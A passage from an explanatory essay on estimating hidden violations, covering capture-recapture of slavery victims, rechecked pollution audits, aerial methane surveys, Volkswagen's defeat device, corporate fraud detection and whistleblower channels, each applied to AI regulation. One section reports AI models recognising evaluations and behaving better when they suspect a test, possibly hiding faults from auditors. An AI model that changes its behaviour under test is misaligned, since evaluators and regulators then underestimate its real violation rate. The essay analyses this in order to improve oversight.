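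The exact match is partly luck. Gjertsen and colleagues had expected the registers to be positively dependent, because the police, the inspectorate and the doctors who certify deaths talk to one another. If the four-register total is complete, the odds ratio between the inspectorate and the mortality register is almost exactly 1. Between the inspectorate and the compensation agency it is about 0.5, which explains that pair's higher estimate. But the total may be incomplete, since the insurers' register covered only about 80% of the market.

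Still, this is a success, though few regulators have such favorable conditions. A death at work is hard to overlook, the law requires employers to report it, and every resident has an 11-digit identity number that links the records almost without error.

### How many victims of modern slavery?

The best-known estimate of hidden lawbreaking in the United Kingdom had none of these advantages. In 2014 the Home Office, the interior ministry, estimated that the country had between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. The statistician Bernard Silverman produced the figure from six lists of known victims, and *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) explained it to a wider public. The estimate became part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

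With more than two lists, the method is called multiple systems estimation, and it can allow for some dependence between lists. If there are six lists, a victim can appear on any of 63 combinations of them, such as "police and charity but nowhere else". A statistical model fits the number of victims in each combination, with extra terms for pairs of lists that share more or fewer victims than expected by chance. It then predicts how many victims are on no list.

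The analyst must choose which pairs of lists get an extra term. Six lists form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible models, not counting those with links among three lists. Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, re-examined the official estimate and found that a small share of these models give quite different totals, and that other reasonable ways of choosing a model may pick one of them. Silverman also proposed a Bayesian method that gave stable results on three sets of slavery data and one on deaths in Kosovo.

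In *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) rejected using the method to count British victims, though they agreed that the number of undetected victims would be worth knowing. In *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) replied that the critics had misunderstood the method. Bales had helped to present the original figure, so he was partly defending his own work.

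The lists alone cannot settle the dispute, because two models can fit all 63 observed counts about equally well and still give different estimates of the unobserved 64th. The problem is worse when lists barely overlap. Two lists of 50 victims with one name in common give an estimate of 2,500 victims, and a second common name halves it to 1,250. If they share no names, the formula gives no estimate. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Modern Slavery*, a later study of how much results depend on leaving out or combining lists, deals with this lack of overlap.

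Defenders can fairly ask what would work better. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) notes that the method is often the only one available, because ordinary surveys may not reach victims. The Rights Lab's *Modern slavery prevalence estimation in the UK*, a review for the UK's anti-slavery commissioner, compared the options. The reviewers wrote in Policing Insight that the best were overlapping lists or carefully designed sample surveys, which no one has tried in Britain. They judged that the 2014 estimate kept closest to standard principles, but called for a new one because the law now covers many more offences. Silverman's 2019 paper lists the Rights Lab as his affiliation, so this praise isn't independent. The estimate seems good enough to show that most victims were unknown, but not to show whether a later figure of, say, 15,000 would mean that slavery had grown.

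### Two lists of AI systems

Suppose a regulator has complaints about 40 AI systems that break a rule, and journalists have exposed 30 such systems, 6 of which are also on the regulator's list. Then 34 systems are known only from complaints, 24 only from the press and 6 from both, for a total of 64. If the lists are independent, an estimated 34 × 24 / 6 = 136 more systems are on neither.

| Odds ratio | Systems on neither list | Total | Share already known |
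| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 68 | 132 | 48% |
| 1 (independent) | 136 | 200 | 32% |
| 3 | 408 | 472 | 14% |

In Oregon, an odds ratio of 3 raised the total by about a fifth. Here the same ratio more than doubles the total, because it multiplies only the hidden cases, and most of the systems are hidden. The method is therefore least reliable when the regulator knows about only a small share of the cases.

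The odds ratio could plausibly be above or below 1. Journalists look for stories in complaints, and readers complain about what they have read, so the same notorious systems would end up on both lists and the true total would be nearer 472. But people who have gone to a newspaper may see no point in also writing to an authority, which would push the total towards 132. The small number of matches adds uncertainty too. If one of the six were a mistake, the estimate that assumes independence would rise from 200 to 240.

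A third list would help to measure the dependence. Incident databases, which collect reports of harm from AI, are one candidate, but they draw heavily on the press, so a regulator should not treat them as independent of journalists' reports. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* dealt with this problem in two official records of deaths that depended heavily on each other by merging them and comparing the result with church records. A regulator could likewise merge incident databases with press reports and compare the result with complaints.

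Procurement records, which show what software public bodies have bought, would be a better list to compare with complaints because they don't depend on anyone noticing harm. They cover only the public sector, so the regulator would have to drop complaints about private companies, just as Boden and Ozonoff dropped injuries that only one source could record. Official registers of AI systems and reports from insiders could serve as further lists.

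But buying a system does not break the rule, so before a regulator could estimate the number of unlawful systems, somebody would have to check whether each system on each list did. The formula assumes that every entry belongs on its list. If 10 of the 40 complaints concerned lawful systems that the press had not covered, the estimate should have been 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 instead of 200. It would be easier to estimate how many systems are in use, lawful or not, which is the denominator that researchers in New York lacked.

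Matching would probably be the hardest step. Injured workers can be matched by name and date of birth. For an AI system, a rejected applicant might complain about "the video interview" at a retailer, a journalist might name the company that built the software, and a contract might name only a reseller, with no identity number to connect the three. The regulator must also decide what counts as one system. If 200 call centres use the same banned emotion-recognition product, that is one product but 200 possible violators, and a list of products cannot be matched with a list of users. The US survey had the same problem with firms and branches. The rules generally bind whoever uses or supplies a system for a given purpose, so the sensible unit is one organisation using one product for one purpose in a given year. The year matters because companies switch features on and off, and a system in a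 January complaint may be gone by the time a reporter looks in June.

Even if records were matched perfectly, the estimate would leave out systems that nobody could notice. In their final report, *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Workplace Injury Rates*, Boden and Ozonoff point out that an injury unknown to the employer is absent from both sources. They consider the method particularly unsuitable for chronic diseases, where neither worker nor employer may realise that the job is the cause. Software that quietly lowers the ranking of some job applicants could go unnoticed in the same way. If 500 unlawful systems exist and 300 of them leave no trace that an outsider could see, complaints and press reports can at best lead to an estimate of 200. More complaints would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 500.

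One of the lists could come from an audit in which inspectors choose whom to visit at random, regardless of complaints. If they found 20 violators and only 3 had already drawn a complaint, complaints would be catching about 15% of violators. If 40 violators had drawn complaints overall, the estimated total would be about 267. This total could include systems the public never sees, if the inspectors had a sampling frame to draw from and could recognise a violation.

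## Reported pollution and independently measured pollution

Overlapping lists omit anything that nobody recorded. Pollution leaves a physical trace, so an authority can take its own measurements and compare them with the figures plants report.

### Auditors who work for the plants they audit

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. A private auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, costs roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

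Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried another arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years. The researchers picked each of these plants' auditors by lottery and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not the date. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

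Towards the end, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the plants' auditors. The table combines the results for all pollutants. The percentages are shares of readings, and I calculated the last row from the others.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid centrally and rechecked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44% | 39% |
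| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| False passes | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' detection rate | 35% | 86% |

Duflo and colleagues estimate that false passes fell by about 80%. They calculate false passes by subtracting the engineers' pass rate from the auditors', so each reading that an auditor wrongly failed cancels out a false pass. The detection rates in the last row are correct only if auditors wrongly failed no readings.

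The regulator could have seen from the audits alone that something was wrong, because real emissions are spread out, while invented readings tend to cluster where they attract the least attention. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors under the old rules placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the legal limit and 7% above it. The engineers found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

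Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The new rules therefore didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms. The experiment can't separate the effects of the lottery, the fee and the rechecks, because every plant under the new rules got all three. The effect of the accuracy bonus can be partly separated, because reported pollution jumped when the bonus started, but this wasn't a randomised comparison.

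About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. But the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them stayed above the limit, so a regulator that tracked only the noncompliance rate would have missed most of the benefit. The dirtiest plants had good reason to make cuts, since the regulator used its harshest sanctions in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was just over the limit and in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

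Two weaknesses remain in the audits. About 30% of the plants submitted no report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that these included especially dirty plants under the old rules. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for the visit. But this cannot explain much of the gap between auditors and engineers, because plants under the new rules also knew the date and their gap was only 5 points.

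Under New York's hiring law, employers choose and pay the auditors who test their software, as Gujarat's industrial plants did with their pollution auditors under the old rules. Nobody has repeated a random sample of the New York audits, so nobody knows how many of the published ratios are accurate.

Assigning the checker may not be enough either. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper on China, studies the companies that run cities' air-monitoring stations. The companies' assignment to cities was unrelated to any city characteristic the researchers could observe beforehand. Yet cities later signed other contracts with their assigned company, and air pollution dropped noticeably around the time of signing. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effects in Gujarat might fade if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

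### Methane leaks seen from the air

Regulators can also take measurements from the air, without relying on the plant's own staff. The EPA largely calculates its inventory of methane from oil and gas by multiplying the number of wells and other equipment by an average emission for each type, whereas aircraft measure the gas actually in the atmosphere.

Sherwin and colleagues (2024), in *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, covered six regions and estimated that about 3% of the gas produced there escaped, roughly three times the government's figure. MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, surveyed more of the industry, using a jet that flew in 2023 over parts of 12 oil and gas basins that supply 70% of US onshore production. An instrument on board measured methane in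 the column of air below, and the researchers used a computer model of the winds to estimate the pattern of ground emissions that best explained the readings.

The model estimated oil and gas emissions in these areas at about 8 million tonnes a year, or 1.6% of the gas produced. The EPA's figure for the same areas was 1.6 million tonnes, a fifth as much. The EPA data were for 2020, but MacKay and colleagues think it unlikely that emissions changed enough in three years to explain the gap.

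The fivefold gap applies to the surveyed areas, not to the national total. The EPA attributes another 6.1 million tonnes to the rest of the onshore industry, which produces only 30% of the oil and gas. If that figure is right, the national total is about 14 million tonnes, or 1.8 times the EPA's 7.7 million. If the rest of the industry leaks at the same 1.6% rate as the surveyed areas, the true total is about 1.4 times the EPA's. The EPA is therefore probably wrong partly about where the methane comes from. MacKay and colleagues suggest that the EPA's averages may not suit every basin.

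Between March 2024 and June 2025, the MethaneSAT satellite measured methane emissions 50% above official estimates on average, according to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*. For the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, the largest US oil field, the satellite figure was nearly four times the EPA's, and a US senator has opened an investigation into the discrepancy (Gizmodo's *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America's Biggest Oil Field*).

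These surveys measure regional totals well. MacKay and colleagues' results broadly agree with independent measurements from the ground, other aircraft and satellites. But each flight lasted about two hours in daylight, and some basins had only one flight, so intermittent leaks could make the annual estimate too high or too low.

Methane surveys are much worse at showing who broke a rule than at measuring total emissions. The jet could pick out single sources only above about 200 kilograms an hour, and in two of the basins more than 35% of the methane came from outside the oil and gas industry, mainly from farms and landfills. Even when a plume is clear, its source's operator may be hard to identify. UCLA's STOP Methane Project (2026), in *New Details Revealed*, named EOG Resources as the "potentially responsible operator" of the second-largest site on its list only after a tip, work by an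 advocacy group and newly found documents. Nor is every plume a violation, because the rules may permit some releases. A regulator can use a methane survey to learn that the official total is badly wrong, but to estimate the noncompliance rate, someone must still match leaks to operators and determine which leaks broke the rules.

### Behaving well on the days that count

An independent measurement is also useful when the official one is accurate but its timing is predictable. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitoring stations record air quality only one day in six, on a schedule set in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to examine air quality in the same places on the other five days.

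The air was significantly worse on the unmonitored days. There is no reason for weather to follow a six-day cycle, and the cycle falls on different days of the week, so weekday traffic can't explain the pattern either. Zou found that polluters briefly suppressed emissions on monitored days, especially in high-pollution periods when a city was at risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. The counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing and mining, according to the American Economic Association.

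Suppose a station monitors pollution one day in six, and pollution is 10% lower on those days. If the usual level is 100, the station reports 90 while the true average is about 98. Its figure is about 8% too low, and running the station for longer would not reduce the error.

Volkswagen could cheat on emissions tests without knowing their dates, because regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed routine. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from portable instruments carried in diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models that had passed in the laboratory emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, up to 35 times for one of them. A BMW they also tested mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty instruments did not explain the high readings.

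The company offered technical excuses for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its next models. According to the EPA's notice of violation, software in the cars detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and turned the emission controls fully on during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

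The laboratory test had a detection rate of zero for this violation, so regulators could have tested every Volkswagen diesel on the road and recorded them all as compliant.

### Why firms pay to be hard to inspect

A plant that knows the monitoring schedule can save money by running clean only on monitored days. If running clean costs $10,000 a day and monitoring takes place every sixth day, the plant pays $10,000 per six-day cycle instead of $60,000. An authority can remove this saving at little extra cost by taking the same number of readings on randomly chosen, unannounced days. A plant that runs clean one day in six would then fail, on average, on five of every six monitored days.

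A manufacturer can spread the cost of cheating software such as Volkswagen's over every unit it sells. If obeying the rule adds $300 to the cost of each car and the software costs $10 million to develop, cheating breaks even at about 33,000 cars. Large producers therefore gain the most from evading a fixed test, as rich taxpayers do from hiding income.

Raising the fine to make up for a low probability of detection also makes it more worthwhile to avoid detection. For example, a firm might gain $70,000 from a violation and have access to the hypothetical concealment described earlier, which costs $50,000 and cuts the risk of getting caught from 20% to 2%.

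| Fine | Expected cost without concealment | Expected cost with concealment | What the firm does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200,000 | $40,000 | $54,000 | Violates openly |
| $400,000 | $80,000 | $58,000 | Violates and conceals |
| $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $70,000 | Breaks even on violating |

When the fine doubles from $200,000 to $400,000, this firm keeps breaking the rule and becomes ten times harder to catch. The higher fine would have stopped it if it could not hide. If many firms are in this position, the authority will count 90% fewer violations after raising the fine, and may well mistake that for success. A test that is harder to recognise or evade would instead make concealment more expensive or less effective.

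### AI models that suspect a test

Regulators and developers judge AI models largely by testing them, and many models can now tell when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one evaluation, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognize tests too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal the test.

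Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, who wrote code to recognise the test, no developer is accused in either report of doing so, and a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In the 96% of cases where the model considered that it might be under test, it may often have behaved no differently. For measurement, it only matters whether the model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested, whatever the cause.

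If it does, a violation rate measured by testing is a mixture:

measured rate = (share of tests recognised × violation rate when the model recognises a test) + (share not recognised × violation rate when it does not)

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real cases, but in only 1% of the cases that it recognises as tests.

| Share of tests recognised | Violation rate in testing |
| --- | --- |
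| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 1.9% |
| 96% | 1.4% |

When the AI recognises 96% of tests, testing understates the problem about sevenfold. An evaluator who knew the other numbers could in principle calculate the 10% rate in real use, but the calculation divides by the 4% of tests that the AI didn't recognise, which multiplies any error in the measured rate by 25. If the measured rate were 1.5% instead of 1.36%, the estimate for real use would rise from 10% to 13.5%.

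The evaluator could also look only at the cases the model did not recognise as tests. With 1,000 tests, that leaves 40, and they may be unusual in other ways, such as being simpler. The evaluator would also struggle to be sure which cases those are. AISI reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one.

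A falling violation rate in successive models could therefore mean that they obey the rule more often or that they recognise more tests. In the table's example, behaviour in real use is the same in every row. Planted violations can calibrate an auditor who inspects a model, but they don't solve this problem if the model hides the planted fault during the audit.

### Whether sampling real use avoids the problem

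The natural remedy is to measure behaviour where it matters, as the West Virginia researchers did when they drove the cars on roads. For an AI model, that means randomly sampling records of its ordinary use and checking them for violations. Because the cases are chosen afterwards, nothing in them can signal a check while the model is working. A model may behave better in ordinary use because it wrongly treats it as a test, but that better behaviour is real and belongs in the violation rate.

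AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI already monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. Internal use may differ from customer use, though, and OpenAI is checking itself. Gujarat's experience suggests that an outside authority should draw the sample from the complete records, assign and pay the reviewers, and have someone else repeat part of their work. If the developer chooses which records to hand over, a random sample represents only those records. Models that people run on their own computers may leave no central record.

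Sampling also works poorly for rare violations. If reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find nothing, they can be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the violation rate is below 0.03%. For a service that handles ten million conversations a day, that still allows up to 3,000 violations daily, even if the reviewers never miss one. Reading more conversations helps, but it costs more, intrudes on more users' privacy and produces more false alarms. Regulators also still need tests, because some of the behaviour that worries them most arises only in situations that have not happened yet.

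Real-use samples can at least show how far to trust the tests. An evaluator could build tests that closely resemble ordinary tasks from the records, then compare the violation rates. If the model breaks a rule in 3% of the real tasks and 0.5% of the matched tests, the rate in tests is about a sixth of the rate in practice, at least for that kind of task. Zou similarly used satellite data to show what the ground stations' schedule had missed.

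## Corporate fraud, tips and whistleblowers

Some violations leave nothing for an outsider to measure. When a company misstates its profits or switches on a banned feature in its software, the only evidence may be a few files and what its staff remember. Regulators depend on those staff to come forward, and can easily mistake the number of tips for a measure of how much lawbreaking there is.

### Why tips can rise while violations fall

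A violation leads to a useful tip only if somebody inside knows about it, decides to speak and reaches an authority that can act:

tips = violations × chance that an insider knows × chance that the insider speaks × chance that the report reaches the right desk

Here is a hypothetical regulator over three years.

| | Violations | Insider knows | Insider speaks | Report reaches the right desk | Tips |
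| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 4% | 50% | 10 |
| Year 2 | 600 | 50% | 10% | 80% | 24 |
| Year 3 | 1,000 | 50% | 2% | 80% | 8 |

In the second year, the regulator opens an anonymous channel and advertises it. Violations fall by 40%, but tips more than double. In the third year, a company fires an employee who spoke up, and others notice. Violations return to their old level, while tips fall below theirs.

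The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, experienced something like the second year. The office handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before, and believes that AI tools caused part of the rise by suggesting the Ombudsman to people looking for help. The last factor can also be very low. In New York, three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls about hiring software never reached the agency.

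The equation treats each violation as if one insider might report it, but the chance of a tip depends heavily on the number of witnesses. If each witness has a 2% chance of speaking and they decide independently, a violation that 50 people know about has a 64% chance of producing a tip, compared with 6% for one that three people know about. Tips will therefore over-represent practices that a whole department can see. The equation also leaves out false tips, which a regulator has to investigate before discarding.

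### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of how much the chance that someone speaks up can vary. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud, and it was not always the person the press had celebrated. For example, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, an energy company, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee known as the Enron whistleblower.

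Employees uncovered 17% of the frauds, journalists 13%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, 7%. The figure for employees may be too low, because some may have secretly tipped off journalists.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees uncovered 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. For every 100 frauds that somebody else exposed, employees exposed about 69 in health care and 16 elsewhere. If other people were equally likely to expose fraud in both settings, health-care employees exposed it at roughly four times the rate of employees elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap to the rewards,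 and it remains after they adjust for differences between industries. Part of the gap could still exist because health-care fraud is easier for staff to see.

Speaking up is also risky. In 45% of the cases that employees uncovered, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. Of those who did, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Congress gave corporate whistleblowers legal protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it affected how many frauds employees exposed.

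These percentages are all shares of the frauds that came out. To learn how many did not, the same economists needed a group of companies where much less fraud could stay hidden.

### What the fall of Arthur Andersen exposed

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms in the United States and checked the accounts of roughly a fifth of large listed companies, including Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen collapsed. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who did not want to be blamed for old problems. Journalists, analysts and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also looked for similar fraud at these companies.

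In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) treated this as a natural experiment. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 companies that had used other auditors, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected the scrutiny, so no company could have behaved better in anticipation of it.

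The calculation is the one in the two-inspector example, with Andersen's clients facing the stricter inspector. If fraud was equally common in both groups, then

share found among other companies / share found among Andersen's clients = normal detection rate / detection rate under scrutiny

If the scrutiny exposed every fraud, the detection rate under scrutiny is 100%, so the ratio on the left is the normal detection rate. The next table applies this to four kinds of misconduct. The counts for each group follow from the totals and ratios that Dyck and colleagues published.

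| | Found at 353 former Andersen clients | Found at 2,404 other companies | Normal detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud that an auditor helped to expose | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Accounts the company had to correct, beyond clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

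The economists' preferred estimate of the detection rate, which pools the first two rows, is 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). They trust the other two rows less because a new auditor can spot bad accounts but will rarely discover that a client has been fixing prices, and because the SEC had little to gain from pursuing a defunct audit firm.

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the estimated detection rate of 0.33 gives about 10% (interval 7% to 14%) for all such fraud, detected or not. The same method gives an estimate of 41% for large companies that had misstated their accounts in some way beyond clerical errors, though Dyck and colleagues warn that many of those misstatements may have been inconsequential.

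The 10% estimate assumes that securities fraud is detected at the same rate as bad bookkeeping. Using the 47% detection rate from the lawsuits instead would lower the estimate to 7%. The economists have a reasonable argument that 47% is too high, but nobody has measured how hard securities fraud is to detect compared with bad bookkeeping. The interval of 7% to 14% accounts only for chance error in estimating the detection rate, not for errors in the assumptions behind it.

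### Were Andersen's clients ordinary companies?

Dyck and colleagues found no significant excess of exposed misconduct among Andersen's clients in 1998–2000, before its collapse. This is evidence against the objection that Andersen was a bad auditor and its clients were worse than average. Andersen's criminal conviction was for obstructing justice, not for poor auditing, and a higher court unanimously overturned it.

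I don't find the last comparison very reassuring by itself. If Andersen had been lax, its clients might have committed more fraud and got caught less often, and the two effects could have cancelled out in the number exposed. Better evidence comes from two scores that accounting researchers use to predict manipulation from companies' published figures. These scores don't depend on anyone getting caught, and Andersen's clients scored no worse than other companies. If the clients had committed 20% more fraud than others, the normal detection rate would be 40% instead of 33%, and the estimate of securities fraud would fall from 10% to about 8.5%.

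The economists repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny had presumably faded, and found no significant difference between the two groups, as one would expect if the clients were ordinary. But the test is weak for shareholder lawsuits, because there were only 53 cases and the ratio was 0.63.

They report that leaving out one industry or region at a time makes little difference. This is true for corrected accounts, where the detection rate stays between 30% and 40%, but for frauds that auditors helped to expose, leaving out communications and transport companies raises it from 29% to 59%. Only 7 of these frauds were among Andersen's clients, so a few cases can change the result substantially.

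The second assumption, that the scrutiny exposed every fraud, is certainly false, and it makes the estimate of how common fraud is too low. About a quarter of the clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to a new firm and may have been reluctant to expose old mistakes. If the scrutiny found only 80% of frauds, the normal detection rate was 27% and about 13% of companies were committing securities fraud. Other companies' auditors probably became more alert after Enron, which would also make the estimate too low. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their estimate a lower bound.

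The estimate is a lower bound only if the extra findings were real, and the added scrutiny may have raised the false alarm rate along with the detection rate. All of the frauds are alleged, since companies settle such lawsuits before a verdict. The economists excluded dismissed lawsuits and settlements below $3 million, but a nervous new auditor could still have insisted on corrections that another would have thought unnecessary. If 10 of the 51 corrections among Andersen's clients were unnecessary, the detection rate in that row would be 42% instead of 34%.

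Most of the other estimates that Dyck and colleagues review lie between 10% and 18%. They come from statistical models, stock-option records and a survey. One model of chief executives' behaviour gives 73%, but it includes a much broader range of accounting manipulation. The methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement suggests that the true figure for large US companies around 2000 was nearer 10% than 3%.

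A similar event in AI could give a regulator the same opportunity. If a prominent auditor of hiring software lost its credibility, for example, its clients would have to commission new audits. The auditor would need a lot of clients, though, because a difference of a few cases can change the estimate. If there had been 5 frauds among Andersen's 353 clients instead of 7, the detection rate in the first row would have been 41%.

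### Where AI insiders can report in 2026

Employees of AI companies have some of the same reasons to stay silent as corporate whistleblowers. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in company equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

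The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in late November 2025. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page says that people with a professional connection to developers the office supervises can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office must normally tell reporters what it has done within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

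Since 2 August 2026, EU law has automatically protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. If reports increase in the autumn of 2026, this new protection could explain the rise even if AI companies broke the rules no more often than before.

The AI Office has two other channels, one for complaints from the public and one for companies that build products on another company's model. Both require the complainant's name. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that when a company complains about its model supplier, the supplier can read the file. The public channel covers only certain systems, such as those inside very large online platforms and those that a developer builds on its own model. Complaints about most other systems go to national authorities. A call-centre worker reporting banned emotion-recognition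 software would therefore often have to find the right national office, and the AI Office might not pass on a report sent to it instead.

California's law on frontier AI developers, SB 53, protects some employees who report dangers. Sayidali and colleagues criticise its threshold, under which a safety warning qualifies only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed who is protected, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may not be protected.

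There is no federal law of this kind. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending them to contractors.

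Sayidali and colleagues consider this broad standard the bill's main strength, because many of the gravest AI risks are not yet illegal. But it makes violations harder to count from the reports, because a total would also include lawful dangers. The European tool is similarly broad. The AI Office can assess a concern whether or not it is a violation, according to a guide by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

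None of these channels appears to have published how many reports it has received, and the Commission's page on its tool gives no figure. California's law requires the state's attorney general to publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, which may be the first official count. Working out the number of violations from that count of tips would require three unknown factors. A regulator could estimate their combined effect from a random audit, as it could for complaints.

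### Asking employees instead of waiting for them

A regulator can also survey insiders chosen at random. This raises the chance of speaking, because an employee who would never write to an authority may still answer a survey. It also removes the last factor in the tip equation, because the answers go straight to the people who count them. The regulator needs a list of employees to sample from, and it should not get one from the employer, who would then know whom it had asked. Payroll tax or social insurance records would be better.

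Interviews with random employees still miss violations that those employees don't know about. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms break a rule, and 30% of the staff at each of these firms know about it. If the regulator asks one random employee at each firm and everybody answers honestly, it will hear of about 30 violators and estimate a noncompliance rate of 3% instead of 10%. If it asks five employees at each firm, it will hear of about 83. But more interviews also produce more false reports. If 1% of the staff at compliant firms wrongly believe their employer breaks the rule, five interviews per firm would produce false reports about roughly 44 of the 900 compliant firms. It is better to ask a few people whose jobs would show them the answer, such as call-centre supervisors in a survey about emotion recognition.

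Surveys can also ask insiders about their industry. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey of 169 chief financial officers that put the share of companies that manage their earnings to misrepresent performance at 18%. Respondents don't have to confess to anything, but they are giving impressions of other people's companies, and they may all have heard rumours about the same few notorious cases.

### Randomised response

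Some employees will not answer an anonymous survey honestly because they doubt that it is anonymous. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a solution called randomised response, in which chance hides what each person's answer means but researchers can still estimate the total.

Each respondent draws a card from a pack. The statement "My employer uses software to read my emotions at work" is on 70% of the cards, and "My employer does not use software to read my emotions at work" is on the other 30%. The respondent answers "yes" or "no" to the statement on the card without showing it to anyone, so the interviewer cannot tell which statement a "yes" refers to.

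Let π be the share of employees whose employer uses the software, *p* the share of cards with the first statement, and λ the share of respondents who answer "yes". A "yes" can come from an employee of a firm with the software who drew the first statement, or from any other employee who drew the second:

λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

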